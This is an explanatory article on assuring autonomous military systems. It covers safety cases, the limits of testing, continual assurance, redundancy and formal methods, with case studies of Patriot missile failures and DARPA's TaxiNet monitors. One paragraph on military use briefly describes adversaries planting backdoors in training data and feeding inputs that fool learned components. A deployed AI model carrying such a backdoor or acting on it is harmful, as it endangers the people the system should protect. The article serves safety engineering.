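# Continual assurance, heterogeneous redundancy and formal methods in safety arguments for autonomous military systems

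## Why testing is not enough, and what the three techniques add

An autonomous military system is a drone, vehicle, vessel or weapon that chooses some of its own actions without an operator directing each one. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, distinguishes autonomous systems, which can respond to situations nobody anticipated, from highly automated ones, which run through responses their designers programmed in advance. The guide also makes artificial intelligence part of the definition, meaning computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence. That is a little narrow for weapons, because it may exclude air-defence systems that pick and engage targets by fixed rules, and these raise many of the same safety questions.

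Before a force fields an autonomous military system, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. Assurance means gathering evidence for that decision and arranging it into an argument. It gives confidence but, as Dstl notes, no guarantee. For most products the evidence comes largely from tests, but tests are not enough for these systems because the acceptable failure rates can be too low to observe and because the software and its surroundings change after delivery. Engineers try to address these problems with continual assurance (reassessing the system throughout its service life), heterogeneous redundancy (backing up its components with different ones) and formal methods (proving some of its properties mathematically).

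### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. British defence bodies call this a "safety case". Under the defence standard that ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) reproduces for Ministry of Defence projects, it should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the parts of an assurance case. Claims state properties of the system or its environment. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument connects the evidence to one top claim through a hierarchy of smaller claims.

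Take an armed drone that must stay inside a marked area. The top claim is that it never crosses the edge. With invented figures, the case might rest on these subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The drone's estimate of its position is never wrong by more than 50 metres | Flight trials, some of them under jamming |
| At top speed, in the strongest permitted tailwind, the drone can turn back within 400 metres | Measured turns |
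| The flight computer orders a turn once the estimated distance to the edge falls to 500 metres, and no other software can cancel the order | Analysis and tests of the code |

When the estimated distance is 500 metres, the true distance is at least 450. The turn takes at most 400, so the drone stays inside with at least 50 metres to spare. Setting out the argument this way also makes its assumptions visible: a limit on the wind, jamming no worse than in the trials, and a correct map of the area.

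Safety cases began in hazardous industries. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* traces them to the nuclear licensing law of 1965 and to the offshore regulations of 1992, which followed the explosion and fires that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, wanted operators to use the safety case to demonstrate to themselves that their activities were safe. Military safety cases have not always served that purpose. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, the reviewer, Charles Haddon-Cave, criticised the ministry's safety cases for their length, their language and how little the operators were involved in them. The Military Aviation Authority itself found that safety cases were too often collections of evidence that was not connected to any claim.

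### The arithmetic of testing

An alternative to the argument would be to fly the drone for a very long time to show that it stays inside.

The usual benchmark comes from civil aviation, where regulators require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10^8 to 10^9 flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a limit of roughly one failure in 10^9 hours.

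Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much testing could support such a figure. Suppose that failures arrive at random at some constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The chance of getting through t hours without one is then e^(−λt). An observer who knows nothing else can treat every value of λ as equally plausible to begin with. A test of t₀ hours without a failure makes the high rates less plausible, by the factor e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over the rates, weighted in this way, gives

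P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000, and about a one in a million chance of lasting another 10^9. To reach even odds of surviving 10^9 hours, it must first run for 10^9 hours without failure, which Bloomfield and Rushby convert to around 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

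Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure of a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the wait is 114 years, and they note that the equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

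Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test records from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the software for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure; by the 130th, for 70 times. Each further gain in reliability required proportionally more testing, probably because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early and the rare ones remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only remedy Littlewood and Strigini saw was another long run without failure. The same applies to any software update.

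A target of 10^-9 failures per hour is often too strict for a weapon. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems tend to have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative design that protects against the system's own faults. If a force would accept one failure in 10^5 hours, the even-odds test takes about eleven years with one drone and a little over a year with ten. The ten-drone test is feasible, but its result is useful only if nobody changes the software during that year and the test range resembles the war, and neither condition is likely to hold.

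Airliners do get certified, and their safety record justifies it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers who understand a design thoroughly can start with, for example, 95% confidence that it contains no dangerous faults. With that confidence, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more. Few aircraft fly in the first year of service, so that year might need confidence for only 10^5 hours, which 10^4 hours of testing can support. The first year's experience then supports the prediction for the second. This reasoning depends on the initial 95% confidence, which has to come from understanding the design.

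### Learned components

In conventional engineering, that understanding comes from tracing. Engineers show that the requirements, if met, would make the system safe in its environment, that the specification satisfies the requirements, and that the code satisfies the specification. They also check that any code the specification doesn't call for does no harm. In the example, a reviewer can trace the requirement to turn back at 500 metres to a line in the specification, and from there to a few lines of code.

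Now suppose that the drone finds its position with a neural network that matches camera images to a map. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples, and no particular weight corresponds to "wrong by no more than 50 metres". The training data take the place of the detailed requirement, but according to Dstl they capture requirements only imprecisely. If the data contain no snow, nobody has in effect specified how the drone should navigate over snow, and there may be no document that shows the omission.

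Learned components also make testing harder. Dstl points out that the correct output is hard to describe, so engineers cannot automatically run large numbers of tests, and when a test fails they may not know how to change the algorithm. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that systems with learned components may not qualify for the tenfold multiplier, without which the tester is back to even odds.

One response is to narrow the claim to particular conditions. An operational design domain is the range of conditions for which engineers have designed and assured a system, such as certain terrain, weather, speeds and kinds of traffic. Dstl observes that a vehicle designed for American interstates should not be expected to do well on British country roads. It applies a similar idea to the inputs of an algorithm. The input domain contains everything that the software can accept, much of it nonsense.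 The operational domain is the part to expect in use, and Dstl includes in it pictures from a broken camera and inputs prepared by an attacker. A test programme that uses only clean pictures therefore does not cover the operational domain. Narrowing the claim still leaves the problem of noticing when the system has left its domain. Dstl concedes that engineers can find it hard to judge how far an input may differ from the training data before the algorithm stops being safe to use.

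### The three techniques

**Continual assurance** addresses change after delivery. Engineers treat the approval given at design time as provisional, then monitor, update and re-evaluate it while the system is in use. Suppose that, two years into service, the air force fits the drone with a heavier missile, which increases its turning distance to 480 metres. The argument in the table now fails by 30 metres, although every test report on file is still accurate. An onboard monitor, a component that checks whether a stated condition still holds, could compare each turn with the 400-metre limit. When a turn exceeds it, the engineers move the trigger point, restrict the speed or withdraw the approval.

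Continual assurance is older than machine learning. Cullen wanted the safety case to be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator, and under ASEMS, projects review their safety cases throughout the life of the equipment. Continual assurance now also has to cover systems that can themselves change in service. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aimed for continual assurance of learning systems because existing methods assume that a system stops learning once deployed. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) divides the work into assurance at design time, at run time and at "evolution time", meaning after an update or reconfiguration. The approach is limited because a monitor checks only the conditions that someone thought to specify.

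**Heterogeneous redundancy** addresses the faults that remain despite efforts to remove them. Designers back up a function with components of different design, so that one fault is less likely to disable them all. The drone might carry a satellite navigation receiver as well as its camera network. Jamming disables the receiver and fog blocks the camera's view, but the two seldom occur together. The practice comes from hardware engineering, where identical spares protect against parts wearing out. Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so software engineers turned to versions written by different teams. Dstl notes that aircraft flight controls already compare parallel channels to catch errors, though with conventional software. Comparing two channels shows that something is wrong but not which channel is at fault, so the designer also needs a third source to compare or a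 cautious default.

Redundancy is attractive because two modest components seem to deliver a reliability that nobody could have tested for directly. If each source of position is badly wrong on one flight in a thousand, and the two fail independently, both are wrong on one flight in a million. This calculation depends on independence, which Littlewood and Strigini consider an unwarranted assumption for software, partly because an input that is hard for one version is likely to be hard for the other. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at the lowest failure rates. In the example, the receiver and the camera might both depend on one faulty map file. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together for one shared reason. Learned components may fail together because they share training data, which Dstl advises assurers to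 look for.

**Formal methods** are mathematical techniques for proving that a model or program has a precisely stated property, and they address behaviour that tests do not reach. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish safety properties ("bad things never happen") from liveness properties ("good things will eventually happen"). The engineer supplies a model of the system and a specification of the property. Verification then either proves that every possible run of the model satisfies the property or produces a counterexample, a run that breaks it. For the drone, a proof could cover every combination of position, heading and speed in the model, while a test flight covers one path through them.

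Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the kind of fault that tests tend to miss. A self-driving vehicle had a planner that set its path, a safety system that braked hard when the vehicle strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited the rate of turn at low speed. Each component was simple by itself. But on a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit could push the vehicle off its path, so the safety system braked. The lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The fault came from an unlucky choice of parameters and appeared only in specific circumstances.

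Formal methods grew out of computer scientists' efforts to prove programs correct, and aerospace took an early interest. Johnson and Butler, at NASA's Langley centre, argued in *Design for Validation* that life-critical computing needs formal validation, and that the mathematics is tractable only if engineers design the system with it in mind. The serious weakness of formal methods is that a proof applies to a model of the system. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce the errors that people and tools make in proofs, but even a flawless proof cannot rule out a mismatch between the model and the world. A drone proved to stay inside a boundary can still cross it if the model assumes the drone turns in 400 metres and the real one needs 480.

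The three techniques depend on one another. A proof needs a monitor to check its assumptions in service, and the monitor needs a trustworthy backup to switch to when an assumption fails. The backup is a good candidate for proof because it is simple. Bloomfield and Rushby base guarded designs on this kind of reasoning. The combination has no acknowledged inventor. *The Federated Aegis*, an unsigned draft from Failure First, calls the three techniques "pillars" but credits nobody with combining them.

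### What differs in military use

Much of the above would also apply to a delivery drone, but the context of military flying varies with each capability. The Military Aviation Authority gives this as the reason airline practice does not carry over neatly. All commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood context, so airlines, manufacturers and maintenance firms can each argue for the safety of their own part of the system.

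*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of research workshops, warns that the environments of autonomous systems may change abruptly and may include adversaries. The even-odds rule assumes that failures arrive at random, at a constant rate. This assumption fails against an opponent who discovers one input that fools the drone, because they can supply that input every time. An attacker may even act before delivery, by altering a small amount of training data to plant what Dstl describes as a backdoor. Backdoors change a network's behaviour only in particular circumstances, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal them. An enemy can also exploit a habit that sounds safe, such as giving way to others, by standing in front of the system to stop it.

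Realistic test data are scarce. Some cannot be collected safely or affordably, even for civil systems, and an enemy has good reason to hide its newest jammers and decoys until it needs them. Simulation can fill some of the gaps, but someone must then show that the simulation is suitable. The software may also have to change quickly to counter those decoys, and a force that updates its drones every month never accumulates a year of failure-free hours on one version. Dstl advises re-testing whenever the data, the algorithm or the hardware changes.

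An autonomous military system may also have nowhere safe to stop. Many civil designs stop when something fails, but Dstl warns that whether stopping is safe depends on the place. A car that is safe in a parking bay would be in danger if it halted in the middle lane of a motorway. A fixed-wing drone cannot halt in the air. If its navigation fails, landing where it is may let the enemy capture its weapon, and flying home requires the navigation it has lost.

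Finally, a weapon is supposed to do harm. The drone in the example could stay inside its area, satisfy every claim in the table and still strike an ambulance. A weapon's reliability has to include distinguishing combatants from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that machines can do this dependably; *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* replies that this objection wrongly treats reliability as a simple measure. Either way, the top claim has to define "safe" by stating whom the system must not harm, under which conditions and how often a failure is tolerable. The definition should preferably list things the system should always do and things it should never do, the form Dstl considers most useful for assurance.

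## The Patriot missile system: failures in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. By Dstl's definition it is highly automated rather than autonomous, but it can fire without an operator's order. Official investigators have examined its fatal failures in detail. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

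A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station for the crew and eight launchers. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are much more likely to be misidentified.

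### Dhahran, February 1991

Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to operate at one site for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf War, the US Army used it from fixed positions against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which fly at about Mach 5. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Scud on 25 February 1991. The Scud hit an Army barracks. The battery had been running for over 100 hours without a restart.

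The battery's radar had to detect the Scud more than once before the system would fire. After the first detection, the computer predicted where a Scud would be at the next detection, then processed only the radar returns from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the radar detected an object there, the system treated it as a confirmed Scud.

The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and on the time since the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as one third has in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The stored value was too small by a fraction ε of about one part in a million, so the computer calculated a true time of T seconds as T(1 − ε).

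This error alone does not explain the failure, as Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, pointed out. The prediction needs only the interval between two radar pulses, at times T₁ and T₂. If the computer converts both times in the same way, the result is

T₂(1 − ε) − T₁(1 − ε) = (T₂ − T₁)(1 − ε),

which is wrong by a millionth of a very short interval. But programmers had modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one of their changes was a more accurate routine for converting the time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one:

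T₂ − T₁(1 − ε) = (T₂ − T₁) + εT₁.

The extra term, εT₁, grows for as long as the clock runs. GAO calculated its effect on the range gate:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. The shift reached that level after about 20 hours and was five times as large after 100 hours. The same flaw would probably have been harmless in the use the designers intended, because after four hours it would have moved the gate for a Mach 2 aircraft by only about nine metres.

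The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when the project office received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift in the range gate after eight hours. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to do so because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not say how long was too long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

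*Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991), an earlier account based on internal Army documents, reports that the new software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February and that no alert was sent to operators. That date is compatible with GAO's if the software took two days to travel within the country. The accounts conflict on whether an alert was sent, and GAO's is more convincing because it describes what the message contained.

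Army investigators thought the clock error was the most likely explanation but said that nobody would ever know the exact cause. GAO, which checked the machine instructions itself, did not express this doubt. Even if the Patriot had tracked the Scud, it might not have saved the soldiers. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about 9 percent of Patriot launches in the war.

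### What would have caught the clock error

The investigators did not ask which assurance technique would have prevented the failure, so the answers here are inferences from their findings.

A check on running time would have been the easiest safeguard to add. The shift is proportional to time, so a 20 percent shift after eight hours means a 50 percent shift after 20. GAO notes that Army officials did not use the Israeli data to work out this limit. If they had, the warning of 21 February could have included an instruction to restart every few hours, and a simple monitor could have counted the hours.

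Such a monitor could have existed before anyone knew about the clock error, because the designers expected a battery to run for only a few hours and an assurance case could have listed this as an assumption to watch. But crews at fixed sites would have broken the assumption every day with no visible harm. Until the Israeli data gave them a reason to take the alarm seriously, they might well have learned to ignore it.

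A proof would have needed an explicit bound, such as "for every running time up to H hours, the calculated interval between two pulses is within 0.0687 seconds of the true one". For the modified software, this holds when H is 20 but not when H is 21. Engineers who tried to prove it for H = 100 would have found the fault without running a battery for four days.

Engineers would also have had to choose the right property and the right version of the program. They could have proved that the new routine converted time accurately, or that the original software calculated intervals accurately, because its errors cancelled. The proof would have failed only for intervals in the modified software, where the errors no longer cancelled. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so engineers would have had to repeat the proof each time.

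Six Patriot batteries defended Dhahran's airfields and seaports, but they shared a design, so they were not heterogeneous backups for one another. The battalion's commander did have some separate information. According to The Seattle Times, a monitor in an underground bunker showed the commander that the Scud had come within about 20 miles of the air base and that Alpha Battery's radar was not tracking it. At Mach 5, a Scud covers that distance in about 20 seconds.

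### The shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. There were also three friendly-fire incidents. Patriots destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. In the other incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) identifies the pilot's aircraft as an F-16 and adds that the battery had targeted it while running on automatic, because the crew had taken cover.

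The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missile attack, but the crew could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that the computer classified objects partly by how they flew. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

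The computer's classification also depended on whether an object answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a ground station sends and an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted form, Mode 1, and an encrypted form, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, and a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, but none came. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had replied to any signal during the mission.

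The battery could not fall back on Mode 1 because it had not loaded the codes. The board thought this might have been because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without that equipment, the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had focused more on generic threats than on Iraqi ones or false alarms. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had followed their procedures, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence.

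Those procedures suited a war with heavy missile attacks, which the Defense Science Board judged to require a largely automatic system and operators trained to trust it. In Iraq, however, there were only nine ballistic-missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Even if the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000 (an invented figure), it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, nearly a third of the total. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 actual engagements were of friendly aircraft.

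There are two accounts of how the F/A-18 was lost. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the official summary, in which one battery reported the jet as a missile, the command centre designated its path as a missile track, and a second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

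In Hawley's version, commanders kept the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone had taken a second look. When a false missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to radar interference, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. This is a personal account rather than an inquiry's finding, though Hawley led the Army's later work on operator vigilance.

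### Identification, monitors and mode changes

An independent identification channel is the technique that best fits the Tornado case. The coalition nominally had one, because Mode 1 could back up Mode 4, but both modes relied on the aircraft's IFF equipment, and a power failure may have disabled both. In that case, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved this aircraft. A better backup would work even if the transponder failed. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which let a battery recognise a friendly aircraft by where it flies. Corridors depend on the pilot keeping to them and the battery knowing where they are. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures for its return, but those procedures did not take account of where the Patriots were.

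A monitor on the transponder might also have saved the crew. Procedures existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but aircrews could use them only if they knew about the failure. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and an IFF test with a control authority after every take-off.

Monitoring across many exercises had already shown that Mode 4 performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. As at Dhahran, there was evidence of the problem before the failure, but no fix arrived in time.

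Formal methods would have done little to prevent the loss of the Tornado. The computer appears to have applied its criteria as written, so a proof that the code matched them would have succeeded. They could have helped more with the F/A-18 if Hawley's account is right, because a verification tool that explored every combination of modes would have found the sequence in which a command to get ready acts as a command to fire. But somebody would have had to ask for that analysis. The designers had no reason to, since they meant automatic mode to fire without an order. The commanders needed the answer, but they had adopted the standby procedure only days before the aircraft was shot down, in the middle of a war.

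### The operator as a second channel

Each battery also had a crew who could have prevented the launch, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had little information apart from what the software gave them. Their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, which gave the software's conclusion without the evidence for it. Suppose again that the software has the invented error rate of one in 10,000, and that an operator judging from separate information would make the same mistake one time in 100. If the errors were independent, the battery would fire at a friendly aircraft on one sortie in a million. If operators in the Tornado case's position instead accept 90 out of 100 false alarms, the rate is about one in 11,000, hardly better than the software alone.

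Operators are also poor at supervising. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People cannot stay alert for long when nothing happens, and those who rarely control a system by hand are slow to notice that it has gone wrong. After the Gulf War, the Army made the problem worse by cutting training and using less experienced crews. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. A distracted operator fails to fire in semi-automatic mode and fails to stop the system from firing in automatic mode.

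Adding more people does not help if they all receive the same false information. In the official account of the F/A-18, crews at two batteries and a command centre agreed with one another and were all wrong. The Defense Science Board called for air-defence systems to share more data. Sharing might have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down was isolated, but it can also spread one site's error to the others.

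Air defences have also shot down friendly aircraft more recently. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) lists three American F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences shot down in March 2026, and a Navy F/A-18 that the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down in December 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift on the Gettysburg did not know that the ship's IFF system had malfunctioned. Returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, and the crew missed several other signs that the aircraft were friendly. According to Janes, the Navy's explanation included a lack of "forceful backup" among the crew.

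An operator is a useful second channel when they have information the software did not use, and the time and training to act on it. The RAF board believed that a wider view of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working transponder. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Operators need time to exercise that control, and they seldom have it against ballistic missiles. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came.

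## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme: assurance that continues in use

Two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, the US Army had data showing that the Patriot's range gate drifted as its computer ran, but nobody used it to issue an instruction to restart. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tried to build this step into the system, so that evidence gathered in use would change both how a vehicle behaves and what its engineers claim about it.

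Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) reported the programme's launch in August 2017. The first phase lasted 18 months and had ended by January 2020, and the Pentagon's test office still listed the programme in May 2022. DARPA's definition of continual assurance covers "functional correctness" as well as safety, and allows for components that keep learning in service. TaxiNet, the neural network that several of the teams studied, finished learning before it was used, so the results below mainly concern changes in the environment rather than in the system itself.

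DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes work on three vehicles in the first phase:

| Vehicle | Evaluation led by | Research teams | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Follow the centreline while taxiing and avoid obstacles |
| MRZR, a light off-road vehicle | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Drive a planned path around obstacles |
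| Underwater vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect structures on the seafloor without a map |

### From assumption to response

Engineers start at design time by writing down the assumptions behind their safety argument. HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* gives the example of a proof that a car will not skid off the road. The proof depends on assumptions about the friction of the surface and the condition of the tyres, and it guarantees nothing if any of them is false. A monitor therefore has to check each assumption while the car is moving.

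According to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), monitors can check the learned component's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs or the state of the vehicle itself. Checking whether an aircraft is still on the runway tests the safety property directly, but by the time the check fails it may be too late to stop. Checking the inputs can give an earlier but less certain warning, because an unusual image does not always lead to a bad decision.

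A monitor for unfamiliar inputs needs a measure of strangeness. At Vanderbilt, Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used conformal anomaly detection on airport images, driving data and the underwater vehicle. In this method, engineers set aside n familiar examples and score each one. The score can come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those in the training data. For each new input, the monitor calculates

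p = (1 + number of set-aside examples at least as strange as the new input) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen limit. With 999 examples and a limit of 0.01, it raises an alarm when no more than nine of the examples are as strange as the new input. As long as new inputs come from the same source as the examples, at most about 1% of them will set off the alarm.

This controls the rate of false alarms but does not show how many dangerous inputs the monitor will catch. That depends on whether those inputs look strange, which engineers can measure only on the dangerous inputs they thought to collect.

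The results then go into a dynamic assurance case, which engineers or software revise as evidence arrives from operation. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) write that revisions during a mission need to give the vehicle a number it can act on, such as the probability that a claim still holds. They think it makes more sense to revise the written argument between missions, at well-defined points, because its purpose is to convince people.

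Finally, the vehicle has to respond to what its monitors detect. According to DARPA, Boeing's test aircraft steered around an obstacle when its monitors detected one. When the monitors detected that something had obscured the camera or added noise to its pictures, the aircraft stopped until it could safely resume.

### TaxiNet: steering an aircraft by camera

TaxiNet is part of an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft on the ground. A camera on the wing photographs the runway. The network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to that line. A conventional controller then steers using these estimates. The research teams worked with different versions of the network and set different limits, so their figures are not directly comparable.

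Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) expressed this requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and searched for violations in a flight simulator. Each 30-second run began at a random hour of daylight, in random weather, up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

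As might be expected, the network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and the aircraft veered off where another runway crossed its own and hid the markings. But the network also did badly on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. They also reran the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimate. Every run succeeded, so the controller was not at fault.

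Retraining on a wider range of images, including extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway, raised the success rate to 86% and cut departures from the runway to 0.5%. Fremont and colleagues still considered a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

A network like this needs safeguards while it runs. The Collins team, whose design Cofer describes, gave the aircraft three conventional ways to estimate its distance from the centreline: satellite navigation, an edge-detecting vision program and an inertial sensor that tracks acceleration. Software selects the estimate with the highest confidence and commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids needless halts on a runway. Another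 monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, so that the aircraft can resume normal speed after a temporary problem.

To test the design, the team used badly trained networks, such as one that had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. In the simulations Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team generated the code for choosing a monitor and a response from formal specifications, with a proof that it was correct. The proof does not cover the accuracy of the estimates, which are also not fully independent. The vision program resets the satellite-based position, and the inertial sensor starts from the better of the other two estimates, so an error in the vision program could spread to both.

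Cofer raises the more general problem of whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because satellite navigation and a runway map give the aircraft's position without any learning. Satellite navigation is also the design's preferred source, so the network is most useful when the best monitor is unavailable. Many other perception tasks, such as telling whether a figure at the roadside is a soldier or a civilian, have no simple alternative.

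Asaadi and colleagues built a statistical model that uses the network's estimates, the current image and the aircraft's recent movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. The model also forecasts about two seconds ahead, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. If the probability that the aircraft is outside the limit is 30% or more, the system treats the safety claim as false. The researchers chose that figure using their industrial partners' engineering judgement, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against that of stopping too often.

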